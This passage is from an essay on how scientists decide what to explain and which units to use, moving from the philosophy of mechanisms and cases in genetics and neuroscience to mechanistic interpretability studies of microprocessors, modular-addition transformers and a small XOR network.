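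Scientists therefore first try to separate a signal from the noise in their data, rather than explain every detail. Woodward considers this search for what to explain especially important in young fields. A real phenomenon should show up under different methods and become clearer as the methods improve. The supposed phenomena of parapsychology have tended to do the opposite. The physicist Joseph Weber thought vibrations in his metal bars were signs of gravitational waves. General relativity predicts such waves, but Weber had not detected any, so a theory of what produced his supposed waves would have explained nothing.

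Researchers can apply these tests before they know anything about a mechanism. Woodward argues that researchers can be justified in trusting their data even without understanding in detail what produced it. But the tests are less helpful for deciding whether something is one phenomenon or several. People remember things under many conditions, but this doesn't settle whether remembering a phone number and remembering how to swim are the same kind of thing.

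### From eye colour to single reactions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molecular Genetics* describes classical genetics as the study of how parents pass traits to their offspring. In the early twentieth century Thomas Hunt Morgan and his collaborators studied this by breeding fruit flies, and they used genes in their explanations before anyone knew what a gene was made of. For example, a fly has bright red eyes if it inherits two copies of a gene variant called cinnabar. If each parent has one cinnabar copy and one normal copy, and passes on one of them at random, the chance of inheriting two cinnabar copies is ½ × ½, so about a quarter of the offspring will have bright red eyes.

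*The chromosome theory of mendelian inheritance* (1990) describes Mendelian genes as functional entities. Geneticists identified them by their role in producing a pattern of inheritance, and biologists then combined Mendelian theory with microscope studies of cells to place the genes on chromosomes. Genes were therefore useful in explanations while their physical nature was still unknown, but those explanations were limited. Mendelian calculations give the proportion of flies with bright red eyes but do not explain how a gene affects eye colour.

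Bechtel and Richardson use the next stage of this history as their example of reconstituting a phenomenon. In the mid-1930s George Beadle and Boris Ephrussi transplanted eye-forming tissue from one fly larva into another, where it grew into an extra eye. Some of their flies had the cinnabar mutation, and others had a mutation called vermilion. Both mutations make the eyes bright red because the flies lack a brown pigment.

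Vermilion tissue developed the normal colour in a cinnabar host, but cinnabar tissue stayed bright red in a vermilion host. Beadle and Ephrussi inferred that flies make the brown pigment through two substances, one formed from the other. Vermilion flies can't make the first substance, while cinnabar flies can make it but can't convert it into the second, so flies with the same visible trait could have different faults. A cinnabar host could supply the first substance to vermilion tissue, but a vermilion host made neither substance and so couldn't supply the second to cinnabar tissue.

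Beadle then changed both the organism and the question. He and Edward Tatum used X-rays to mutate a bread mould that normally makes nearly everything it needs from sugar, salts and one vitamin. They looked for strains that grew only on a richer diet, then added substances one at a time to find out what each strain could no longer make. In 1944 Adrian Srb and Norman Horowitz used this approach to study how the mould makes the amino acid arginine. The table shows the growth pattern of three types of mutant.

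| Mutant | Nothing added | Ornithine added | Citrulline added | Arginine added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No growth | Growth | Growth | Growth |
| B | No growth | No growth | Growth | Growth |
| C | No growth | No growth | No growth | Growth |

The mould makes ornithine, turns it into citrulline, and turns citrulline into arginine. Mutant C makes citrulline but can't turn it into arginine. Mutant B can't turn ornithine into citrulline, and mutant A fails at some step before ornithine. Since an enzyme carries out each step, Beadle and Tatum's work led to the hypothesis that each gene controls one enzyme.

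The researchers now had to explain whether a single reaction occurred, which suited the gene much better than eye colour did, since many genes affect eye colour. The close match resulted partly from the researchers' choices. In 1946 Max Delbrück objected that the method favoured the hypothesis, because a mutation that disabled several functions at once might kill the mould even on a rich diet, leaving no strain to test. Horowitz later produced evidence that this bias was too small to explain the results, but the objection was reasonable. Researchers who are free to choose both the phenomenon and the unit can find a good match by leaving out the cases that don't fit.

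*Reconstituting Phenomena* (2015) distinguishes moving down to the parts of the original phenomenon from moving up to a more abstract description. The geneticists moved down, from the colour of an eye to one of the reactions that contribute to it. This reaction was a new explanandum that would help explain the old one. They did not find that Morgan had been wrong about the inheritance of eye colour, and a quarter of the offspring in the cinnabar cross still have bright red eyes.

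### One memory or several

The change in how psychologists classified memory was closer to a correction. After surgeons removed his hippocampus, a patient known as H.M. could not form new memories of events, but he could still learn new tasks. When the psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to trace a star that he could see only in a mirror, he improved over several days, although he did not remember having done it before. Psychologists now distinguish declarative memory, which covers facts and events, from procedural memory, which covers skills.

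Many mechanists regard the division of memory into two kinds as a case in which learning about mechanisms changed the phenomenon. Craver wrote in 2004 that H.M. provided evidence of distinct mechanisms, and that treating memory as one thing lumps two together. Colaço (2020) argues in *Recharacterizing scientific phenomena* that psychologists had separated the two kinds before they could explain either. At most they knew that learning a skill did not require the hippocampus, which did not explain how people learn skills. Colaço thinks it more plausible that they split memory because the two kinds behaved differently.

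Both accounts are partly right. The evidence for distinguishing two kinds of memory was what H.M. could and couldn't do. But the two kinds work together in most people, and the difference was so plain in H.M. because a surgeon had removed part of his brain. Intervening on a candidate part can therefore expose a difference in behaviour even when nobody knows what the part does.

### From selective neurons to populations

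For much of the twentieth century, neuroscientists looked for selective neurons, whose firing depends on a particular property, such as the angle of a bar or the presence of a face. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the field moved from these cells to information carried jointly by many neurons, and then to how that joint activity changes over time. As the unit of study changed, the question "How does the brain recognise objects?" became several narrower questions about what information a group of neurons carries, how it is organised, and how other neurons use it.

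A simple count was one reason to doubt that each neuron has only one function. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) report that when monkeys learn a demanding task, about 40 per cent of randomly sampled neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, are involved in it. If each neuron contributed to only one task, two such tasks would occupy 80 per cent of the neurons, leaving too few for a third. Monkeys can learn more than two such tasks, which means that many neurons must contribute to more than one.

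Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys doing a memory task. A monkey saw two pictures in sequence. After a one-second delay, it had to either recognise the sequence or recall it by looking at the pictures in the right order. There were 12 possible sequences and two versions of the task, making 24 conditions. Many neurons had mixed selectivity, meaning that their responses depended on a combination of factors. For example, a neuron might respond strongly to one picture in the recognition task but not in the recall task.

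Rigotti and colleagues then eliminated individual neurons' selectivity for one aspect of the task, such as whether it required recognition or recall, and found that they could still decode that aspect from the population. The analysis kept the selective neurons but altered their recorded responses so that, on average, each neuron responded equally to both versions of the task, although Hu and colleagues describe this as excluding those neurons. An invented example shows how information can survive this change in two neurons, whose responses are given in spikes per second.

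| Task | Picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Apple | 10 | 10 |
| Recognition | Boat | 0 | 0 |
| Recall | Apple | 0 | 10 |
| Recall | Boat | 10 | 0 |

Each neuron averages 5 spikes per second in both tasks, so neither appears to carry any information about the task. Neuron 1 also averages 5 for each picture, so a researcher looking for selective cells would probably discard it. But anyone who reads both neurons can identify the task every time, because they fire at the same rate during recognition and at different rates during recall.

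Neuron 1 also lets other cells respond to combinations of task and picture that they could not pick out from more orderly neurons. Suppose the brain had one neuron for the task and another for the picture, and a third cell could only add up weighted signals from them and fire when the total was high enough. No choice of weights would make the third cell fire for recognition with an apple and recall with a boat but for no other combination. With neuron 1 as an input, it could do this easily. Rigotti and colleagues measured this flexibility as the dimensionality of the population's activity, which is roughly the number of separate coordinates needed to describe its responses to the different conditions. Dimensionality was high when the monkeys performed correctly and fell sharply when they made mistakes.

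That last result is correlational evidence that mixed selectivity matters to behaviour. Something else, such as a lapse of attention, might cause both the fall in dimensionality and the mistake. Rigotti and colleagues made a strong case that the population is a unit, but a weaker case that it is a component.

Neuroscientists also continued to study single neurons. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* describes neurons in the monkey prefrontal cortex that responded only to number or only to the animal's decision, alongside others with mixed responses, and suggests that the purely selective neurons may be important nodes in the network. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* sets out another view, in which selectivity varies continuously across neurons and the highly selective ones are only the extreme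 of the range. The mixture also varies by region. In monkeys doing a working memory task, Dang, Li and colleagues (2022) found that neurons with mixed selectivity were more common in the prefrontal cortex than in the parietal cortex, which is further back in the brain.

The new unit also raised the question of where mixed selectivity comes from. In models, it can arise simply because neurons receive random connections from cells that carry information about the task. But *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity* (Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues, 2014) compared such models with recordings and found that the models only partly reproduced the recorded pattern of selectivity.

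### What justifies a new description

Philosophers use "recharacterisation" for a change in the description of a phenomenon during research, including splitting one phenomenon into several or merging several into one. Mechanists often say that learning about a mechanism can justify such a change. Craver and Lindley Darden describe two errors that learning about mechanisms can reveal: lumping together phenomena that different mechanisms produce, and splitting a single phenomenon into many. Bechtel and Richardson write of "feedback between phenomena and explanatory models".

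Colaço accepts that scientists often redescribe a phenomenon after trying to explain it, but he denies that the explanation usually justifies the new description. A description of a phenomenon covers its features and the conditions that produce or prevent it. Colaço argues that scientists should change the description when they find evidence against it. For example, they might create the conditions that were supposed to produce the phenomenon and observe different features, or observe its features under conditions that were supposed to prevent them.

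Two mechanisms can start under the same conditions and have the same result, so finding two does not show that the description of the phenomenon is wrong. Colaço thinks that scientists in this position should suspend judgement, which means running more tests on the description they have rather than rejecting it and looking for a new one. For instance, a clockwork watch and a quartz watch both tell the time. Finding a battery in one is a reason to check whether the two respond differently to cold or neglect, but it does not show that they do.

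His main evidence is long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in the strength of the connection between two nerve cells. Terje Lømo discovered it in the 1960s by stimulating cells in the hippocampus of anaesthetised rabbits with rapid, high-voltage pulses. The receiving cells then responded more strongly for minutes or longer. In 1973 Tim Bliss and Tony Gardner-Medwin reported the same effect in awake rabbits, and the researchers broadened the description to include nearly normal conditions. Nobody was trying to explain the effect at that stage, so a mechanism could not have justified the change.

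Neuroscientists later found two signs that potentiation involves more than one mechanism. In the hippocampus, the early phase depends on bringing extra receptors to the receiving cell's surface, while the late phase depends on making new ones. Elsewhere in the nervous system, some potentiation does not require the NMDA receptor, which is essential to the form Lømo studied.

Researchers agreed on most of these findings but disagreed about whether the phases of long-term potentiation were distinct phenomena. To decide, they investigated how to trigger each phase and how long each lasted. In 1993 Bliss and Graham Collingridge distinguished the phases only tentatively. By 2018, after more work on their triggers, Bliss and colleagues were confident that there were two forms. Researchers agree more about the potentiation found in other parts of the nervous system. Many now count it as a separate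 phenomenon, citing differences in its strength and triggers. The stimulation that triggers the NMDA-dependent form prevents some of the others.

Colaço allows for exceptions. If a mechanism cannot start under the conditions given in the description, learning about the mechanism shows that the description is wrong. But to replace the description, scientists also need to know the right conditions, and a list of parts may not include them.

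The line between learning about a mechanism and testing a description is less clear than Colaço needs. A drug that blocks the NMDA receptor prevents one form of potentiation but not the other. If the drug counts among the conditions that prevent the phenomenon, finding different mechanisms will nearly always reveal the kind of difference Colaço requires. He can reply that only some conditions count, such as those that matter for the role of potentiation in the brain. But then scientists have to decide which conditions matter, and they may disagree. Researchers would face the same choice if they found that two sets of units in a language model produce refusals. Disabling one set would stop some refusals but not others, and the researchers would have to decide whether that alone makes the two groups of refusals different behaviours.

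### Measuring working memory

Feest (2017), in *Phenomena and Objects of Research in the Cognitive and Behavioral Sciences*, argues that the debate overemphasizes explanation. She says psychologists spend much of their time trying to find out what they are studying. She calls their objects of research "epistemically blurry", meaning that the scientists themselves do not understand well what these objects are or where their limits lie.

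Her example is the capacity of working memory, which holds information for a short time. In 1956 George Miller put it at seven items, plus or minus two. In 2000 Nelson Cowan argued for four, plus or minus one. The estimates could differ so much because people combine items into larger units, a process psychologists call chunking. Someone who repeats the digits 1, 9, 4, 5, 2, 0, 0, 1 may have stored eight digits or two familiar years.

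Cowan tried to identify chunks by controlling for people's existing associations in long-term memory. Critics replied that he could not be sure he had prevented people from forming other chunks, that his definition of a chunk was too weak, or that results might not carry over from one sense to another. Feest points out that both sides were trying to describe a feature of working memory, not to explain anything. They used effects such as chunking as evidence for their descriptions.

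She also finds that mechanists use "phenomenon" both for specific regularities, such as the chunking effect or the way mice search a maze, and for much broader things, such as spatial memory. When Craver and Darden say that spatial memory is the phenomenon to be explained, it is unclear whether they mean the behaviour of mice in mazes or a general ability to get around. If they mean the general ability, researchers still have a lot to find out about it before they look for a mechanism. For example, psychologists have asked whether people's mental maps are accurate and consistent, and whether the maps have a point of view.

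Feest argues that philosophers who pair a clearly defined phenomenon with a mechanism yet to be found give a misleading picture of most research, though she does not reject the mechanistic account of what an explanation is. Her criticism seems right about working memory, but the example also shows how hard it is to separate describing a phenomenon from searching for its parts. A chunk is a proposed unit of memory, and researchers cannot measure working memory's capacity without deciding what counts as a chunk, so they needed to know something about the units to describe the phenomenon.

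### The cycle of kinds

Francken, Slors and Craver (2022), in *Cognitive ontology and the search for neural mechanisms*, find this kind of circle throughout cognitive neuroscience. Psychologists can't observe a mental capacity directly, so they give people tasks that are supposed to require it. In the stop-signal task, people press a key when they see a face, unless they get a signal to stop. In the Simon task, they sometimes have to press a button on the left in response to something on the right. Psychologists use both tasks to measure response inhibition, the ability to hold back an action, but the Simon task might instead measure how people choose between responses.

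One way to find out whether the two tasks involve the same capacity is to see whether they involve the same mechanism in the brain. But no two mechanisms are identical in every detail, so scientists have to decide which differences matter. Francken and colleagues compare a lodestone with an electromagnet. Both attract iron, but whether they are the same kind of thing depends on how much detail we include. It is also unclear whether the electromagnet's power supply is part of the magnet or a background condition. Scientists settle such questions by asking what is relevant to the capacity they are studying, which is circular if they are examining the mechanism to identify that capacity.

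Francken and colleagues argue that scientists usually avoid a vicious circle because they return to a different question from the one they started with. For example, expectations help people see a picture in visual noise. Some evidence suggested that the brain suppresses the information it expects, so that only surprises get through, while other evidence suggested that it sharpens what it expects. At a coarse level these are the same mechanism, since both use predictions to improve vision. In 2012 Peter Kok and colleagues ran a new experiment in which sounds led people to expect particular striped patterns, and the results favoured sharpening. To choose between the mechanisms, they had to go back to behaviour and tasks, but they used different tasks from the ones that had raised the problem.

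The history of temperature is similar. People first judged heat by touch and built instruments that roughly agreed with it. They then came to trust the instruments enough to correct their sense of touch. For example, water from a deep well feels warm in winter and cool in summer, but a thermometer shows that its temperature hardly changes.

So the circle need not be vicious, but it may still lead to the wrong answer. Francken and colleagues admit that science might settle on tasks, capacities and mechanisms that fit one another well when a different set would fit better. They also leave open whether a science can have more than one stable arrangement. Agreement among the three is weak evidence if researchers have adjusted each to suit the others. Successful predictions and effective treatments are better evidence, because revising a psychological definition does not change whether a drug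 works.

*A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience* (van Bree, 2023) proposes a more orderly procedure. In a "premechanism" stage, researchers link the computations involved in thinking to events in the brain, which narrows down where and when the mechanisms operate. They then work out how organised parts of the brain carry out the computations. This order makes sense if researchers start with a good list of computations. Francken and colleagues argue that the list may need to change once work on the mechanisms is under way.

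### The limits of case studies

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the philosophers who revived interest in mechanisms tended to work from detailed studies of "key developments in twentieth century biology". A development usually counts as key because it succeeded. If a hundred research groups began with uncertain units and a shifting explanandum, and three of them eventually found a mechanism, historians would probably write about those three. Their accounts might be accurate, but we couldn't use them to estimate a new group's chances.

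Hindsight also affects how people tell the story. LibreTexts' *The Function of Genes* describes how, in 1908, the physician Archibald Garrod connected the inherited disease alkaptonuria with a missing enzyme, more than thirty years before Beadle and Tatum's experiments. He now seems to have found the right explanandum early, but geneticists at the time had no obvious way to distinguish his suggestion from others that led nowhere.

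The lesson drawn from a historical case also depends on where the account ends. An account of genetics that stopped in 1945 would end with the phenomenon and the unit matched, one gene to one enzyme. Biologists later learned that some enzymes contain protein chains encoded by different genes, and that some genes do not code for a protein at all.

Philosophers can read the same case in opposite ways. Mechanists often cited H.M. and long-term potentiation as examples before Colaço used both cases against them. The historical record usually includes what scientists found and when they changed their descriptions, but it is often less clear which finding persuaded them and whether it should have.

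Case studies are better for refuting general claims than for estimating error rates. Morgan's group explained patterns of inheritance with units whose physical nature they did not know, so explanation doesn't always have to wait for that knowledge. But even from a long list of such successes, we couldn't estimate how often researchers in that position settle on the wrong units. We would need systems whose real parts someone already knows.

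## Experiments on small systems that can be checked completely

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested the methods that neuroscientists apply to brains on a microprocessor, because engineers designed every part of it and know what each one does. Nobody designs the parts of a trained neural network, but researchers can run a small enough network on every possible input and compare a proposed explanation with everything it does.

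### A microprocessor running video games

The chip was a version of the MOS 6502, which early Apple, Commodore and Atari machines used. Enthusiasts had photographed it under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, which act as switches, are connected. A simulator can use this wiring diagram to calculate the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three behaviours of an animal. The simulator was too slow to play the games for long, so Jonas and Kording studied only how they started up.

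"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" reports an experiment in which each transistor in a simulated microprocessor was removed in turn to see which of three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games. Some of these stopped only one, so a neuroscientist might have concluded that they were "Donkey Kong transistors" or "Space Invaders transistors".

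Jonas and Kording call this result "grossly misleading". The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two binary digits, that any program might use. For example, all three games might add numbers while starting up, while only game 1 subtracts and none multiplies.

| Operation that needs the removed transistor | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Fails | Fails | Fails |
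| Subtraction | Fails | Starts | Starts |
| Multiplication | Starts | Starts | Starts |

Disabling the subtraction transistor would stop any game that subtracts, even though the transistor seems specific to game 1. The multiplication transistor looks useless only because these three games don't need it yet.

Transistors are real parts of the chip by any of the usual criteria, and Jonas and Kording could record from and remove every one. But they chose the wrong things to explain. The games differ because their programs differ, while the chip runs them all in much the same way, by fetching an instruction, carrying it out and fetching the next. Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if they had made the chip repeat one arithmetical operation. The transistors whose removal stopped the chip from adding correctly would then have been a good first guess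 at the adding circuit.

That circuit is also a part of the chip, and an engineer explaining the chip would mention it more often than any single transistor. So the transistors were correct units, but not the only useful ones. An earlier analysis that Jonas and Kording reproduce came closer to the engineer's division. It sorted transistors in one region of the chip by their connections, and some of the groups did particular jobs, such as storing a digit or reversing a signal. An explanation of the chip needs this kind of grouping by job, though Jonas and Kording are unimpressed by it because the chip has only one physical type of transistor.

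Recording from transistors instead of removing them also produced misleading results. The activity of some transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen, but Jonas and Kording report that none of the five they display is directly related to brightness. The activity probably varied because the games were at different stages. A statistical summary of all the transistors did better. Patterns appeared in it that matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Those signals are real, but identifying them does not explain how the chip adds.

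### A network that adds on a circle

In the chip experiment, the parts were known but the behaviors to be explained were badly chosen. Researchers who study modular addition in neural networks know exactly what behavior they want to explain, but not which parts produce it. Modular addition is the arithmetic of clocks. Three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to add modulo 113. The training data contained 30 per cent of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible sums. The network memorised these quickly but got most of the others wrong until it had gone through the training data about 10,000 times. Its accuracy on the unseen sums then rose to nearly 100 per cent, a delayed improvement that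 researchers call grokking.

Nanda and colleagues argued that the network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. Let w be the angle from one number to the next. The network represents a number a by the two coordinates of its position, cos(wa) and sin(wa). It then combines the coordinates of a and b by two rules from trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

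sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) · cos(wb) + cos(wa) · sin(wb)

These are the coordinates of the sum. The circle takes care of the "modulo" part, since going past a full turn returns to the start. Finally, the network gives each possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) · cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) · sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens when c is the right answer.

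To add 5 and 4 modulo 7, let w be a seventh of a turn, or 51.4 degrees. The number 5 is at 5w, or 257.1 degrees, with coordinates (−0.22, −0.97), and 4 is at 4w, or 205.7 degrees, with coordinates (−0.90, −0.43). The rules give (−0.22, 0.97) for the sum, which is the position of 2. The top row of scores below comes from this circle, and the next row comes from a circle on which consecutive numbers are two sevenths of a turn apart.

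| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One seventh of a turn | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Two sevenths of a turn | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

On each circle alone, the right answer scores only 0.38 more than the nearest wrong answers, but these differ from circle to circle, so the right answer's total is 1.60 higher than the next highest. With 113 numbers on a single circle, the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five circles, with frequencies of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A frequency of 14 means that consecutive numbers are 14/113 of a turn apart.

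The evidence for this algorithm was unusually good. A weighted sum of the five cosine scores accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's outputs over all sums and possible answers. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs greatly increased the network's loss, a measure of error, while removing everything else reduced it by 70 per cent. The researchers also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons in the middle layer with simple trigonometric formulas, which raised the loss by only 3 per cent.

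The units in this explanation are frequencies, each represented by many neurons, whereas *Zoom In* looked for units by examining what single neurons respond to. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the work to other mathematical operations and reported strong evidence that the network performs "a completely understandable algorithm".

### From "it multiplies" to a sum of rectangles

The rules for adding angles require the network to multiply cosines and sines, but the neurons in its middle layer can only add weighted inputs and replace negative totals with zero. Nanda and colleagues showed that some attention heads produced approximate products and that the middle layer's output contained the right combinations. They didn't show how the middle layer had formed those combinations, so "multiplies" was a placeholder for that step.

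Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that some networks can do modular addition without multiplying the inputs. They trained transformers to add modulo 59 and, in some of them, fixed the attention to weight every position equally. They argued that the networks with fixed attention use an algorithm they called the Pizza, rather than the one Nanda and colleagues had described, which they called the Clock. A Pizza network finds the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on a circle, which only requires adding and halving. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the circle's centre, as do the midpoints of these four pairs that add up to 2 modulo 7.

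| Pair | Direction of midpoint | Distance from centre | Direction doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 51.4° | 1.00 | 102.9° |
| 5 and 4 | 231.4° | 0.90 | 102.9° |
| 0 and 2 | 51.4° | 0.62 | 102.9° |
| 6 and 3 | 231.4° | 0.22 | 102.9° |

The midpoints lie on opposite sides of the centre, but doubling their directions and subtracting any full turn gives 102.9 degrees, the position of 2. The scores for 6 and 3 are weak because those numbers are nearly opposite each other, so their midpoint is close to the centre. In general, the Pizza score is the Clock score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre.

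In this account, the network doubles an angle instead of multiplying, but the doubling also had to be explained. Zhong and colleagues gave a formula that approximately doubles an angle using only absolute values, but noted that trained networks do something more complicated. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues object in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) that Zhong and colleagues had established the doubling by running the middle layer on every input, and so knew what the layer did but not how it did it.

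Yip and colleagues found the answer in a pattern in the weights. Each neuron in the middle layer responds most strongly to midpoints in a particular direction, and it pushes the output towards the direction at twice that angle. In an invented layer of six neurons with preferred directions 60 degrees apart, a midpoint at 231.4 degrees activates three neurons. The midpoint's distance from the centre scales all the activations equally, so we can ignore it.

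| Preferred direction | Activation | Direction of push |
|---|---|---|
| 180° | 0.62 | 0° |
| 240° | 0.99 | 120° |
| 300° | 0.37 | 240° |
| 0°, 60° and 120° | 0 | None |

Adding the three pushes as arrows, each as long as its neuron's activation, gives an arrow that points to 95.7 degrees. The correct direction is 102.9 degrees, and twelve evenly spaced neurons would give 103.6. An error of 7 degrees doesn't change the answer when there are seven positions 51 degrees apart, but it would modulo 59, where the positions are only 6 degrees apart.

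As the number of neurons grows, the sum approaches an integral, the exact area under a curve, and each neuron contributes one rectangle to the approximation. If s is the direction of the midpoint and φ sets a neuron's preferred direction, the integral is

∫ max(0, cos(s + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2s − wc)

taken over a full turn of φ. Since 2s is the same direction as w(a + b), the right-hand side is the Clock score, up to a constant. The midpoint's distance, left out here, makes it the Pizza score.

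In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the sum over real neurons differed from the integral by 3 to 5 per cent, depending on the frequency. They also proved limits on this error without trying every input, but these were much looser, at 48 to 70 per cent, because the proofs could not account efficiently for the neurons' uneven spacing. The account describes a common but not universal outcome of training. When they trained networks from 151 random starting points, each neuron's input and output weights had the same main frequency in 100 of the networks. Across those 100, the errors were below 10 per cent for 82 per cent of the frequencies.

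### One algorithm or two

Yip and colleagues also found, puzzlingly, that the Clock formula fitted the outputs of their main Pizza network better than the Pizza formula did, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86 (an R² of 1 is a perfect fit). Zhong and colleagues had found the opposite in a network of the same kind, where the Pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent.

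Zhong and colleagues measured the network's output with its input cut down to one circle at a time, whereas Yip and colleagues measured the whole output. The neurons of a Pizza network also respond weakly to a frequency twice their main one. Doubling the angles brings together numbers that are opposite each other on a circle, so this weak response helps with exactly the pairs for which the main circle's scores are poor, and the combined scores look like those of a Clock. Whether the Pizza formula is the better description therefore depends on whether the aim is to explain what one circle contributes or what the whole network does.

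Only about a third of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer networks met their strict test for arranging the numbers in circles. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. Zhong and colleagues left those for later study and did not claim that there were only two algorithms.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) have since argued, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one strategy, which resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem from number theory. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder leaves several candidates, but only 10 fits both. The networks use approximate clues instead of exact remainders. In the example of 5 + 4, the first circle favours 1, 2 and 3, and the second favours 5, 2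 and 6, so only 2 is on both lists.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. They grouped the middle-layer neurons that share a frequency and plotted the inputs to each group for every pair of numbers. In both kinds of network the points formed a flat disc, as the midpoints of pairs of points on a circle do, rather than the ring that the Clock algorithm requires. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

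The disc is strong evidence that the two kinds of network give their middle layers the same sort of information, but their outputs still differ. Zhong and colleagues had measured how little the score for the right answer depended on the distance between the two inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1, with higher values meaning less dependence. The value was 0.85 for their example Clock network and 0.17 for their example Pizza network. McCracken and colleagues allow that implementations of one abstract algorithm can differ in detail. So even when we know every weight in a network, the number of algorithms we count depends partly on how much detail we include.

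### Did the first account already explain?

Nanda and colleagues' account seems to explain a good deal when we ask particular questions. It explains why removing frequency 14 would increase the network's errors but removing frequency 15 would not. It also helped them discover how grokking happens in this network. They followed the key frequencies through training and found that the network built most of its general method between about the 1,400th and 9,400th pass through the data, when it still got most unseen sums wrong. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as training removed what the network had memorised. Neither finding depended on knowing how the middle layer multiplies.

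But the account didn't explain details of the middle layer, such as how many neurons each frequency needs or what would happen if the neurons' preferred directions were unevenly spaced. On those points, saying "it multiplies" only restated the phenomenon. The account was a good mechanism sketch but was wrongly called complete. Yip and colleagues answered these questions for networks with fixed attention. Nanda and colleagues studied a network that had learned its attention, so the new account applies to it only if Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right that both kinds of network have the same disc.

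He, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* that earlier work had not fully explained how single-frequency neurons combine into a solution. They studied simpler networks, with 512 neurons and no attention, that add modulo 23. Each neuron's signal is noisy, but the neurons that share a frequency have evenly spread preferred directions, so the noise cancels and the network picks the right answer by something like a majority vote. They also give an etiological explanation of why a neuron ends up with one frequency. Several frequencies compete within the neuron early in training, and which one comes to dominate depends on their sizes and alignment in the random starting weights.

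*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that this theory assumes frequencies are the right units, because it writes the weights as sums of waves before analysing how they change. Sums of waves can describe any list of weights, so this step is no evidence that the network works with frequencies. The better evidence is that so few frequencies are enough and that removing them has specific effects.

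The shape of the waves isn't settled either. He and colleagues found weights that follow smooth cosine curves almost perfectly, but *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes similar networks whose input weights are closer to square waves, which jump between two values. Some of these networks had trained on data with so many wrong answers that they scored only 0.40 per cent. The researchers read off the positions of the waves in the weights and built an idealised network from them, which got 95.8 per cent of sums right. So finding the pattern in a network's weights does not show that the network can add. In the vocabulary of mechanisms, the waves in the failing networks are units but not components of successful addition, because those networks do not add successfully.

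### Thousands of explanations for four inputs

Researchers took months to work out each of the handful of candidate explanations in the dispute over Clocks and Pizzas. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks so small that a computer could search through the candidates. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that computes "exclusive or" (XOR). It takes two inputs, A and B, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. The phenomenon fits in a table with four rows, and there is no doubt about what the neurons are, so if fixing the phenomenon and the basic units guaranteed a unique explanation, this network should have one.

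Méloux and colleagues searched in two ways that correspond to common practice in interpretability. In one, they looked for circuits and then interpreted them. They counted a circuit as perfect if it gave the right answer on all the test data with the rest of the network deleted. They then tried to label each neuron in the circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and accepted a set of labels as an interpretation if the gates always agreed with the neurons' activations. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

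In the other search, the researchers started with an algorithm and looked for neurons that might carry it out. To test a match, they ran the network on one input while giving the chosen neurons the activations they would have on another, and made the corresponding change in the algorithm. They counted a match as perfect if the network and the algorithm always gave the same output. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

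A made-up network with four neurons shows how incompatible circuits can both pass. Neurons 1 to 4 compute A + B, A + B − 1, A − B and B − A, in that order, with negative results replaced by zero. The output is (0.5 × neuron 1) − neuron 2 + (0.5 × neuron 3) + (0.5 × neuron 4), and anything above 0.25 counts as a 1.

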